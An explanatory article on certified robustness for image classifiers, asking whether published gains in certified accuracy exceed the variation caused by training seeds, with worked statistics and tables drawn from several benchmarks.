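# Do reported gains in certified robustness exceed training-seed noise?

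## What certified accuracy measures and what a training seed changes

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a neural network's answer stays the same under every change to its input up to a stated size. Researchers want such guarantees because changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier name the wrong object, and defences that merely survive the known attacks have a poor record. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a network still read correctly after a strong attack with 200 steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network read it as a two.

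Researchers measure certified robustness by certified accuracy, and they often claim that a new method raises it by a few percentage points, or by a fraction of one, after a single training run. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, call such gains unconvincing because the certified accuracy of their networks varied by more than that when only the random seed changed.

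### Robustness at one input

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Write f(x)ⱼ for the score of class j and y for the correct class. The network is locally robust at x, with perturbation radius ε, if

argmaxⱼ f(x′)ⱼ = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The double bars with the ∞ sign stand for the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The allowed inputs form a box around x, where each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common radius is 2/255, which lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some work instead uses the L2 norm, the ordinary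 Euclidean length of the change, and the same radius means something different in each norm.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove the condition above for one input. The exact problem is NP-hard, so in practice some inputs exhaust any reasonable time limit. A verifier can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample, or no result. Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a coarser method if time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too.

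Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy, because the allowed perturbations include leaving the input unchanged, but it can be far lower. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods for certified robustness, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained one CIFAR-10 network against simulated attacks. It reached 88.67% natural accuracy and withstood strong attacks at ε = 2/255 on 72.41% of the images, but their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. A network that they trained for provability had 78.82% natural accuracy and 64.41% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy therefore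 depends on both how robust a network is and how easily a verifier can prove it, and a robust input without a proof counts as a failure.

Definitions vary a little. Le and Cao compare the network's answer at x′ with its own answer at x, whether or not that answer is correct, so an image that the network consistently misclassifies in the same way counts as robust. Results under the two definitions can differ by at most one point for a network with 99% natural accuracy, but could differ by as much as 16 points for one with 84%.

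### A proof by intervals

The simplest way to prove robustness is to track a range of possible values through the network. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network, 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output can be read as a margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, so a positive output means a correct answer. The example here uses the input (0, 0) and a radius of 0.9, numbers chosen for illustration.

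1. Both x₁ and x₂ lie in [−0.9, 0.9].
2. Their sum lies in [−1.8, 1.8].
3. After the ReLU, the value lies in [0, 1.8].
4. Two minus that value lies in [0.2, 2].

The margin never drops below 0.2, so the network is robust at (0, 0). The four lines of arithmetic prove this for all of the infinitely many inputs within the radius. For a general radius ε, the lower bound on the margin is 2 − 2ε, so the proof works for every ε below 1. At ε = 1 the bound is zero, and the proof can't rule out a tie.

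In a real network, the same steps use matrices. A layer that computes Wx + b turns a box with centre μ and radius r into a box with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer applies the function to both ends of each interval. This method is called interval bound propagation (IBP), and Gowal and colleagues say it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

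The interval is exact in the toy network, but it is usually too wide because a box doesn't capture which neurons move together. Suppose the margin were 1 + h₁ − h₂, with h₁ and h₂ both equal to ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The two terms cancel, so the margin is always 1. Interval arithmetic instead gives 1 + [0, 1.8] − [0, 1.8] = [−0.8, 2.8], and the negative lower bound means it can't certify the prediction (own arithmetic). *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem in a small network where the rival class always trails by at least 0.3 points, but the interval bound allows it to lead by up to 0.6.

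Stronger verifiers recover many of these cases by tracking more of the relations between neurons. Where that is not enough, they split a ReLU into its two linear pieces and treat each as a separate, easier problem. On the CIFAR-10 network with 64.41% certified accuracy, plain intervals proved robustness for only 0.62% of the images.

### Three families of methods

Robustness is hard to prove for ordinary networks, so nearly all progress comes from changing how people build or train them. The doubtful gains that Le and Cao list come from three families of these methods.

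The largest is IBP-based certified training, which optimises a bound on the worst-case loss to make the network easier to verify.

- IBP itself, in the version of Gowal and colleagues, mixes the ordinary loss with a loss computed from the worst ends of the output intervals, and raises ε slowly from zero because the early bounds are so loose.
- CROWN-IBP, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, keeps the boxes for the inner layers but bounds the final margins with tighter linear functions.
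- SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, first runs an attack to find a damaging point in the allowed region and then propagates only a small box around that point.
- TAPS pushes boxes through the first part of the network and runs an attack on the rest, so that an overestimate and an underestimate partly cancel.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss.

SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP train on a loss that no longer bounds the true worst case. The guarantee is no weaker, because a verifier checks the trained network. However, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that IBP's loose boxes give the best training results.

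A Lipschitz-bounded network has an output that cannot change faster than a known rate. Suppose, for illustration, that its margin at x is 0.6 and that the margin can fall by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input. Then no input change smaller than 0.3 can change the prediction. The certificate is computed directly from the margin, without a search.

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier that takes a majority vote over a model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. If the lead in the vote is large enough, the result cannot change within some radius of the input. One can only estimate the lead from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated probability. Zhang and colleagues point out that this works for any model. Smoothing is usually used with the L2 norm. For the L∞ norm, Mao and colleagues cite a recent smoothing method with 51.98% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10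 at radius 2/255, well below MTL-IBP's 64.41%, so a gain is only meaningful against a baseline with the same norm, radius and dataset.

### What the seed controls

Computers generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed procedure to a starting number, called the seed, so the same seed yields the same sequence. Training uses these numbers to set the initial weights, order the training examples, vary the images with random flips and crops, and, if the method uses dropout, choose which neurons to switch off at each step. Methods that run attacks during training typically also start each attack from a random point.

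One seed may control all of this randomness or only part of it. *Match One, Learn with Graph*, a 2026 paper on object detection, uses a single number to initialise four random number generators: Python's, the one in the numerical library NumPy, and those of the PyTorch framework on the processor and on the graphics cards. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that handle images and text together, reports that its three seeds changed the initial weights and the dropout but not the order of the data, so it treats its reported spread as a lower bound. Two papers that both report a "standard deviation over three seeds" may therefore have varied different sources of randomness.

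Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of variation at a time, with 200 seeds for each, on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. Initial weights and data order contributed about equally. Bouthillier and colleagues also warn against simply adding the contributions, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) illustrates the problem with small language models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. Independent contributions would have combined to about 0.0105 (own arithmetic). These figures are rough, with five models per condition, but they fit the idea that almost any early disturbance can send training to a different end point and that a second one adds little variation.

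Even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same network. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes 24 retrainings of an image generator with initial weights, data order and training noise held fixed. The only remaining differences came from rounding, because several graphics cards working together do not always add numbers in the same order. These differences compounded until the final weights typically differed by 5 to 6% of their norm. Most of the spread in the scores still came from the deliberate random draws. None of this work concerns certified training, so it can help decide what to vary but not predict how large the effect on certified accuracy should be.

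Training the new method and its baseline with the same seed does not remove seed noise from the comparison. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) explains that the seed may happen to give one method a particularly good start and the other an ordinary one. If the two methods differ in architecture or draw random numbers in a different sequence, sharing a seed does not even give them the same start.

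### Claims about a network and claims about a method

The claim that a network is certified on particular inputs applies to one finished set of weights. Training with another seed would produce a different network with its own proofs, but it would not change the first network's proofs, so the claim has no seed noise. (A smoothing certificate can be wrong with a small stated probability, but that error comes from the sample of votes.) Anyone deploying a particular network needs this claim, and it holds even if results vary widely between seeds.

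The claim that a training method gives higher certified accuracy is about all the networks the method would produce, including those from seeds that nobody has run. Most papers on certified training make this kind of claim, since they propose methods for others to use. Seed noise matters here because a score from one run is a single draw from the distribution of those networks' scores.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, drew this distinction for language processing and showed how easily people confuse the two claims. They trained 100,000 networks on each of seven text-labelling tasks, all with the same code and settings, and split them at random into two groups, which they treated as rival methods. They then compared single networks from each group using a standard significance test at the 5% level. Depending on the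 task, 11 to 34% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, although the two "methods" were identical.

The significance test correctly showed that those pairs of networks differed by more than the limited size of the test set could explain. But finding that one network is better than another does not establish that its training method is better. On one English task, a difference of about 0.42 points was enough for significance, yet one in twenty pairs of networks trained with the same method differed by more than 0.83 points. These networks were small by today's standards and their scores were not certified accuracies, but the same reasoning applies to any training procedure that uses random numbers.

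*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) points out that a method also has settings such as the learning rate, and that networks differing only in their seed are a small and biased sample of what the method can produce. Seed noise is therefore only part of the uncertainty in a claim about a method.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose someone trains a baseline method five times, changing only the seed, and gets certified accuracies of 35.0, 35.3, 34.7, 35.2 and 34.8% (invented numbers). The mean is 35.0%.

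The seed standard deviation measures how far single runs scatter around their mean. The five deviations are 0, 0.3, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.2. Their squares add up to 0.26. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives 0.065, and the square root is about 0.25 points. More runs would allow a more precise estimate of this spread but would not shrink the spread itself, because it is a property of the method.

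The standard error is the uncertainty of the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.25/√5, or about 0.11 points. Unlike the standard deviation, it shrinks with more runs, and twenty runs would halve it.

With five runs, multiplying the standard error by 2.78 gives a 95% confidence interval of 35.0 ± 0.32, or roughly 34.7 to 35.3%. The factor of 2.78 allows for estimating the standard deviation from so few scores. If many people repeated the five-run experiment and each computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the method's true mean, provided that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The interval is for the mean, so the next single run may fall outside it.

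Suppose a single run of a new method reaches 35.4%, 0.4 points above the baseline's mean. Four of the ten possible pairs among the five baseline runs also differ by at least 0.4 points, even though the method is the same. Published gains can be about this small. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the published figures that Mao and colleagues collected are 34.97% for IBP and 35.44% for MTL-IBP, a difference of 0.47 points. How can we tell whether a gain of this size comes from the method or the seed?

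## The 2026 seed experiment and its case against small gains

To measure seed noise directly, Le and Cao trained the same network many times on each of two image datasets, changing only the seed, and compared the spread in scores with the gains claimed in eleven papers. They first posted their preprint in January 2026 as a study of pruned networks, which have had some connections removed to save computation, and later rewrote it to focus on seeds.

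### Ten networks per dataset

Le and Cao trained ten four-layer ResNets on each of two datasets, MNIST and Mars Frost, changing only the seed within each group of ten. Mars Frost consists of pictures of the Martian surface from the orbiting camera HiRISE, and the network has to tell whether a picture shows frost. A ResNet is a common type of image network in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output.

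They trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability on unperturbed training images. This loss does not account for perturbed images or how easily a verifier can bound the network. They stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy on the test images.

Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN, one of the stronger verifiers that split hard problems into easier ones, on 100 test images per network. They gave it five minutes per image and repeated the test at several radii. Their score, which they call certified robustness, also counts wrong answers that provably cannot change.

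| | MNIST | Mars Frost |
|---|---|---|
| Radii (L∞) | 0.006 to 0.008 | 0.0003 to 0.0009 |
| Seed standard deviation of natural accuracy | 0.057 points | 0.198 points |
| Seed standard deviation of certified robustness, smallest at any radius | 20.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Seed standard deviation of certified robustness, largest at any radius | 28.9 points | 11.8 points |

A standard deviation of 28.9 points matches that of scores drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. Two networks with such scores would differ by about 33 points on average. On Mars Frost, two networks would differ by about 6 to 13 points on average, depending on the radius, if the scores follow a bell curve (own arithmetic).

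The largest MNIST spread in certified robustness is about 500 times the spread in natural accuracy (own arithmetic), but the stopping rule exaggerates this contrast. Because every network trains until it reaches the same accuracy, the accuracies end up close together whatever the seed. The rule may also widen the spread in certified robustness, because networks with some seeds reach the threshold sooner and so get less training. Even so, someone who saw only the accuracies of these ten networks couldn't tell that a verifier can prove far more about one than about another.

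A small check in *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems for catching verifiers that claim false proofs, gives some reason to attribute Le and Cao's spread to training rather than to the verifier. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses random numbers in the attack that searches for counterexamples. On one network, the verdicts were the same for every verifier seed. On another, the share of problems for which it found a counterexample ranged from 55.6 to 66.7% over five seeds, and the remaining problems always timed out. Counterexamples and timeouts both count as "not certified", so changing the verifier seed would not have changed the certified score on either network. However, both networks were tiny, with inputs of five by five pixels.

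The small radii also matter. The usual MNIST radii of 0.1 and 0.3 are 12 to 50 times as large as the radii here. If Mars Frost pixels run from 0 to 1, as MNIST's do, the largest Mars Frost radius is less than a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image (own arithmetic). A network without special training tends to lose its certificates quickly as the radius grows, so a study of such networks has to use small radii to find anything to measure.

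A large spread between seeds may also appear only at radii where the score falls steeply. Suppose that certified robustness drops from 90% at radius 0.006 to 10% at 0.008 (invented numbers). A seed that shifts this curve sideways by only 0.0005 then changes the score at a fixed radius by 20 points. The same shift would hardly matter at a radius where nearly every image has a certificate, or where nearly none has. This would explain how the same ten Mars Frost networks can have a spread of 4.9 points at one radius and 11.8 at another. The seed standard deviation therefore depends on the radius as well as the architecture and dataset.

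### The case against the eleven papers

Le and Cao collected the gains in certified accuracy that eleven papers from 2019 to 2026 reported. They ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and the second largest was 8.5. According to Le and Cao, none of the papers gave a confidence interval or any other estimate of uncertainty.

They then asked whether the seed standard deviation is larger than these gains. Ten networks give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so they used a chi-square test, which allows for that. Write s for the standard deviation of the ten scores and σ₀ for the value to beat. If the true standard deviation were σ₀ and the scores followed a bell curve, the quantity

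(10 − 1) × s² / σ₀²

would follow a chi-square distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of networks. Its average is 9, and it exceeds 16.9 in only 5% of experiments. A result above 16.9 is therefore evidence that the true standard deviation is larger than σ₀.

For the largest Mars Frost spread and the second-largest gain, the calculation goes as follows.

1. 11.8 / 8.5 is about 1.39.
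2. The square of that is about 1.93.
3. Nine times 1.93 is about 17.3, just above 16.9.

If the true standard deviation were 8.5, the chance of a result at least this large (the p-value) would be about 0.044. Le and Cao give 0.0456, which is consistent with an unrounded standard deviation of about 11.75 (own calculation).

The table sets this result beside some other combinations of spread and gain.

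| Spread (points) | Gain (points) | Chi-square value | p-value | Source of the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28.9 | 9.85 | 77.5 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ | Le and Cao |
| MNIST, 20.5 | 9.85 | 39.0 | 0.00001 | own arithmetic |
| Mars Frost, 11.8 | 9.85 | 12.9 | 0.171 | Le and Cao |
| Mars Frost, 11.8 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 0.0456 | Le and Cao |
| Mars Frost, 6.3 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 0.84 | own arithmetic |
| Mars Frost, 4.9 | 2.04 | 51.9 | 0.00000005 | own arithmetic |

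Le and Cao conclude that the MNIST spread is larger than every gain they found, and that the Mars Frost spread is larger than every gain but one. They ask researchers to report confidence intervals.

This argument is serious even if the seed doesn't explain any particular gain. If a paper reports a gain of four points from one run of each method, readers can't tell whether a second run of each would show the gain again. Le and Cao show that the usual reassurance, that seeds change natural accuracy only slightly, can fail completely for certified scores. Researchers who report a gain therefore need to show that their own noise is small. Readers also can't assume that a network with a lucky seed is a good one, since the scores of the Mars Frost networks on two different sets of test images sometimes correlated only weakly.

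### Networks that nobody trained for certification

The difficulty is that Le and Cao measured the spread in networks with ordinary training, whose certified robustness was a by-product. They then applied it to the eleven papers, which are about networks built or trained to be certified.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, provide an unusually clean test of how much the training objective matters. They start from a "teacher" network trained against simulated attacks, then train a "student" with the same seven-layer architecture on a mix of two losses. One loss falls as the student's probabilities on attacked images get closer to the teacher's probabilities on the clean versions. The other is the IBP loss.

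On MNIST at radius 0.1, the teacher withstood strong attacks on 98.97% of the test images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten. The student withstood attacks on 98.55% and had a certified accuracy of 98.53%. The same thing happened in all five settings, including one where the teacher was the attack-trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier. The students' certified accuracies ranged from 28.19% on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, to 98.53% on MNIST.

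After ten failures in a row, the teacher's true certified accuracy could still be as high as about 26% (own arithmetic, at 95% confidence). That is far below 98.53%, and the architecture was the same. The result is also less independent of earlier work than it looks, because Melis and colleagues took four of their five teachers from the networks that Mao and colleagues had published.

A second experiment by Melis and colleagues is closer to Le and Cao's situation. On TinyImageNet, they lowered the weight of the IBP loss step by step from 0.05 to 0.0005. Certified accuracy rose at first, because the network could fit the images more freely, and then collapsed. Le and Cao trained their networks with neither an IBP loss nor attacks. When the loss doesn't include certifiability, how certifiable a network turns out to be can vary with the seed.

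For MNIST, one can also put a limit on the noise. A proof that no change of up to 0.1 alters the answer also covers every change of up to 0.008. An IBP-trained network from Mao and colleagues had 98.26% certified accuracy at radius 0.1 and 98.87% natural accuracy, so its certified accuracy at Le and Cao's radii must lie between those two figures, which are 0.61 points apart. Two more seeds could widen that range only by moving one of its ends, and the seeds that Mao and colleagues tried moved each end by less than about a tenth of a point. The seed standard deviation for such networks, on the same digits and at the same radii, therefore can't be much more than half a point, compared with the 20.5 to 28.9 points that Le and Cao found (own arithmetic).

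The two architectures differ, so training may not explain the whole contrast. The limit is tight only because MNIST at radius 0.008 is very easy for a network trained to withstand 0.1. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the same method certifies about 35% of the images and classifies about 49% correctly, the same reasoning would allow a good deal of noise. The MNIST case does show that Le and Cao's figures don't describe certified scores in general.

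Le and Cao's abstract describes the effect of randomness on robustness verification as unknown, but *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) had already measured seed noise across ten seeds of IBP training. It trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, at radius 0.3, to check whether seed noise could overturn the paper's main comparison between kinds of bounds. An interval of two standard deviations around the IBP scores would not have changed the conclusions. Only IBP took little enough computation to repeat, though, so the check had to assume that the noise of one method indicates something about the noise of the others, an assumption that Le and Cao make on a larger scale.

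More recently, Mao and colleagues and Melis and colleagues reported three-seed standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.90 points for certified training. Three seeds give an imprecise estimate, and these figures cover the IBP family rather than Lipschitz-bounded networks or randomized smoothing. Still, IBP-family training is much closer to the methods in most of the eleven papers than an ordinary ResNet is.

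Le and Cao's result applies fully to ordinarily trained networks. Many people verify networks that were not trained for verification, and a second seed could give them a very different answer. Le and Cao are also right about the burden of proof. Their experiment shows that a stable natural accuracy does not imply a stable certified accuracy, so whoever proposes a new method has to measure the stability of certified accuracy separately. But 28.9 and 11.8 are not estimates of the noise in the eleven papers' results, so they do not show that the gains in those papers are smaller than the noise.

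### One radius out of six

Even if the Mars Frost figures did carry over, the claim that the spread exceeds all but one of the gains relies on the largest of the spreads at six radii. At the other five, the standard deviation was 6.3 points or less, which is already below 8.5.

Picking the largest of six results makes a small p-value more likely. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 6 × 0.0456, or about 0.27, and the result is then no longer significant at the usual 5% level. This correction is harsh here because the six radii share the same ten networks, so their results are likely to rise and fall together. The right figure is probably between 0.0456 and 0.27. The evidence is weak even without the correction, since a spread of 11.6 points instead of 11.8 would have failed the test (own arithmetic).

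The test also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Chi-square tests of a standard deviation are sensitive to this assumption, and one or two unusual networks out of ten could determine whether a p-value of 0.0456 falls above or below the significance threshold. This hardly matters for MNIST, where every spread is at least twice the largest gain, so no reasonable correction would change the conclusion.

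The Mars Frost spreads may also come partly from the small test set, because each score is a percentage of only 100 images. Networks that are equally good overall but fail on different images will score differently by chance, with a standard deviation of up to 5 points when about half the images have certificates (own arithmetic). Five of the six Mars Frost spreads are close to that.

Ten networks are too few to establish whether the true Mars Frost spread is below 8.5 points at those five radii, because a measured standard deviation of 6.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 4.3 to 11.5 (own arithmetic). By Le and Cao's test, a spread of 4.9 points is significantly larger than any gain below about 3.6 points, and a spread of 6.3 is significantly larger than any gain below about 4.6 (own arithmetic). The smallest published gain, 2.04 points, is well within that range at every radius.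 Without the one extreme radius, the case against the smallest gains would therefore still hold, but the case against gains of 5 to 8.5 points would not.

### Gains smaller than the standard deviation

Le and Cao compare the gain with the standard deviation of single runs. A significant result in their test means only that runs with different seeds vary by more than the gain, not that the gain is zero. Similarly, men are measurably taller than women on average, and would still be if heights within each group varied more.

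A gain smaller than the seed standard deviation can still be real, because averages vary less than single runs. If both methods have a seed standard deviation of s and each gets n runs, the standard error of the difference between their means is s × √(2/n). With the largest Mars Frost standard deviation, 11.8, and twenty runs per method, the standard error is about 3.7 points. The largest gain, 9.85 points, would then be 2.6 standard errors from zero (own arithmetic), which is good evidence of a real improvement.

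Small gains take more runs to confirm when seed noise is high. With s = 4.9, a gain of 2.04 points reaches the conventional 1.96 standard errors only after about 45 runs of each method. Mao and colleagues needed 270,000 seconds, or 75 hours, to certify one CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255 with their best-scoring method at that radius. Certifying 45 such networks would take one graphics card about 140 days (own arithmetic), and the baseline networks would need certifying too. It is understandable that researchers publish single runs when certification takes this long, but that doesn't make a single run more informative.

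Le and Cao's standard is too lenient on the papers they criticise when each method is run only once. The difference between two single runs includes the random variation of both, so chance alone gives it a standard deviation of s × √2. If the two methods were identical, about 48% of such comparisons would still show a difference of at least s in either direction. A single-run gain must exceed about 2.77 × s to be statistically significant at the 5% level (own arithmetic, assuming normally distributed scores and a known s).

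The objection about the six radii therefore carries less weight. Even with the smallest Mars Frost spread, 4.9 points, instead of the largest, the threshold for a single-run gain is about 13.6 points, and all eleven published gains fall below it. Le and Cao could have used the smallest spread and still reached their conclusion if the Mars Frost networks had been a fair stand-in for the networks in those papers, provided that each gain came from one run per method.

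The conclusion therefore depends largely on which noise figure applies. At a seed standard deviation of 0.68 points, the highest that Mao and colleagues measured in their main settings, the threshold is about 1.9 points, and even the smallest gain, 2.04 points, would exceed it. At 0.90 points, the highest figure from Melis and colleagues, the threshold is about 2.5 points, and that gain would fall below it (own arithmetic).

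## Finding the seed noise that applies to the method in question

The noise figure for a claimed gain should come from networks that match those in the claim as closely as possible in training method, architecture, dataset, perturbation radius and verifier. Using the wrong dataset alone can make the estimate badly wrong. For the same six training methods on the same kind of network, the seed standard deviation of certified accuracy is about seven times as large on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 as on MNIST at 0.1 (own arithmetic).

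Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. Mao and colleagues certified 64.41% of the images on the MTL-IBP network with the full verifier, but only 23.31% with the linear bounds of CROWN-IBP, which need less compute. A seed standard deviation measured with the full verifier may therefore not hold for the linear bounds.

The best source is the paper that makes the claim, because any repeated runs it reports use exactly the same method and setup. If it reports only single runs, the next best source is a benchmark in which someone else trained the method, or closely related methods, several times. For IBP-based training, the most useful such source is the appendix of CTBENCH.

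### Six methods with three seeds each

Mao and colleagues trained six methods with three seeds each in five settings. The methods are IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP and STAPS, which applies TAPS to the small box that SABR uses. All the networks use CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional design, and each method has its own tuned hyperparameters. The verifier first tries bounds that are quick to compute, then spends up to 1,000 seconds on each image that they fail to certify.

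The table gives the seed standard deviations of certified accuracy in percentage points. The last three rows are own arithmetic.

| | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| SABR | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| TAPS | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
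| STAPS | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| **Pooled** | **0.06** | **0.12** | **0.42** | **0.35** | **0.26** |
| 95% interval for the pooled figure | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.58 | 0.19 to 0.43 |
| Pooled figure for natural accuracy | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Pooling combines several rough estimates of a spread into a better one. If method k has nₖ runs and standard deviation sₖ, the pooled standard deviation is

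s = √( Σ (nₖ − 1) sₖ² / Σ (nₖ − 1) ).

The weights are equal when every method has three runs, so the formula reduces to squaring the standard deviations, averaging the squares and taking the root. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

1. The squares of 0.68, 0.58, 0.22, 0.09, 0.27 and 0.37 add up to 1.065.
2. Dividing by six gives 0.178.
3. The square root is 0.42.

Each standard deviation measures scatter around that method's own mean, so differences in quality between methods don't inflate the result. Averaging the six standard deviations without squaring them would give 0.37, which is too low because a standard deviation from three runs falls about 11% short of the true value on average. Its square matches the true variance on average.

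Mao and colleagues do not state whether they divided the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs (three) or by one less (two), which corrects for estimating the mean from the same runs. Both are common, and NumPy divides by the number of runs by default. If they divided by three, all the figures should be about 22% higher, and the pooled figure for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 should be 0.52 (own arithmetic). It is worth checking the released code before relying on a margin of a tenth of a point.

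In Le and Cao's ordinary networks, the certified spread was up to 500 times the natural one. In certified training, the row for natural accuracy shows that the two spreads are about the same size in four of the five settings, while at MNIST 0.3 the certified spread is 3.5 times as large.

### How vague a standard deviation from three runs is

Any single entry in the table is a poor guide to the noise of that method. The chi-square quantity in Le and Cao's test, (n − 1)s²/σ², also gives a range for the true standard deviation σ. For three runs, it lies between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95% of experiments. Solving for σ at the two ends gives

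s × √(2/7.38) = 0.52 s and s × √(2/0.051) = 6.3 s.

The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives these ranges (own arithmetic):

| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| Six methods with 3 runs each, pooled | 0.72 to 1.7 |

The interval for three runs is so lopsided because three scores can land close together by chance. Three runs give a standard deviation below half the true value more than one time in five. TAPS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a measured standard deviation of 0.09, but the true value could be from about 0.05 to 0.57. A paper that reports "± 0.09 over three seeds" has therefore not shown that its method is stable to a tenth of a point.

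Pooling narrows the interval about as much as running one method thirteen times, but only if all six methods have the same true noise. Chance alone can produce a gap as large as the one at 2/255, where IBP's 0.68 is more than seven times TAPS's 0.09. If all six methods had a true standard deviation of 0.42, the largest of six three-run estimates would typically be about 0.63 and the smallest about 0.14, and a ratio as large as the observed one would occur in about one in five such experiments. In the other four settings, the ratio between the largest and smallest estimate is between 2.2 and 4.2, slightly below the 4.4 that is typical of equally noisy methods (own arithmetic).

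So these runs give no reason to call TAPS steadier than IBP, or to treat 0.68 as IBP's noise level. They also don't prove that the methods are equally noisy, because three runs each are too few to detect even a twofold difference in noise. The pooled figure is the best available guess at the noise of a method in this family, and a cautious reader can use the upper end of its interval.

The same assumption clearly fails across datasets. The pooled variance at CIFAR-10 2/255 is more than 50 times that at MNIST 0.1, and chance alone would rarely produce a ratio above about 3.3 (own arithmetic). A single average over all thirty combinations would therefore be too high for MNIST and too low for CIFAR-10.

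### Different architectures can have different noise

Earlier repeated training runs show that the architecture has to match too. Their accuracies are out of date, but there are far more of these runs than in the CTBENCH appendix. The results are usually given as verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy and so has the same standard deviation.

In their 2019 CROWN-IBP paper, Zhang and colleagues trained ten small MNIST networks five times each at four radii. The networks differ in the number and width of their layers.

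| Radius | Smallest seed standard deviation (points) | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.7 |

I calculated the medians myself. The smallest value corresponds to less than one image in a test set of 10,000, so it is either a remarkable coincidence or a mistake.

Even without that value, the designs differ too much in seed noise for one pooled figure. If ten designs were equally noisy, the largest of their five-run standard deviations would be more than 6.7 times the smallest in only 5% of experiments. The observed ratios are 30, 10 and 17.5 at radii 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 (own arithmetic). One unusual run can produce a large standard deviation, and the test is sensitive to such runs, but they would also distort a pooled figure. At radius 0.2, a single design contributes 84% of the total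 variance, and leaving it out lowers the pooled standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.13.

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) wanted to shorten the phase in which training slowly raises ε from zero, which at the time could take hundreds of passes through the data. They trained three larger architectures with plain IBP, CROWN-IBP and their own improved version of IBP. For each method, they trained a seven-layer convolutional network five times, and two larger designs with shortcuts, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, three times each. I calculated the pooled seed standard deviations below.

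| | Seven-layer CNN | Wide-ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

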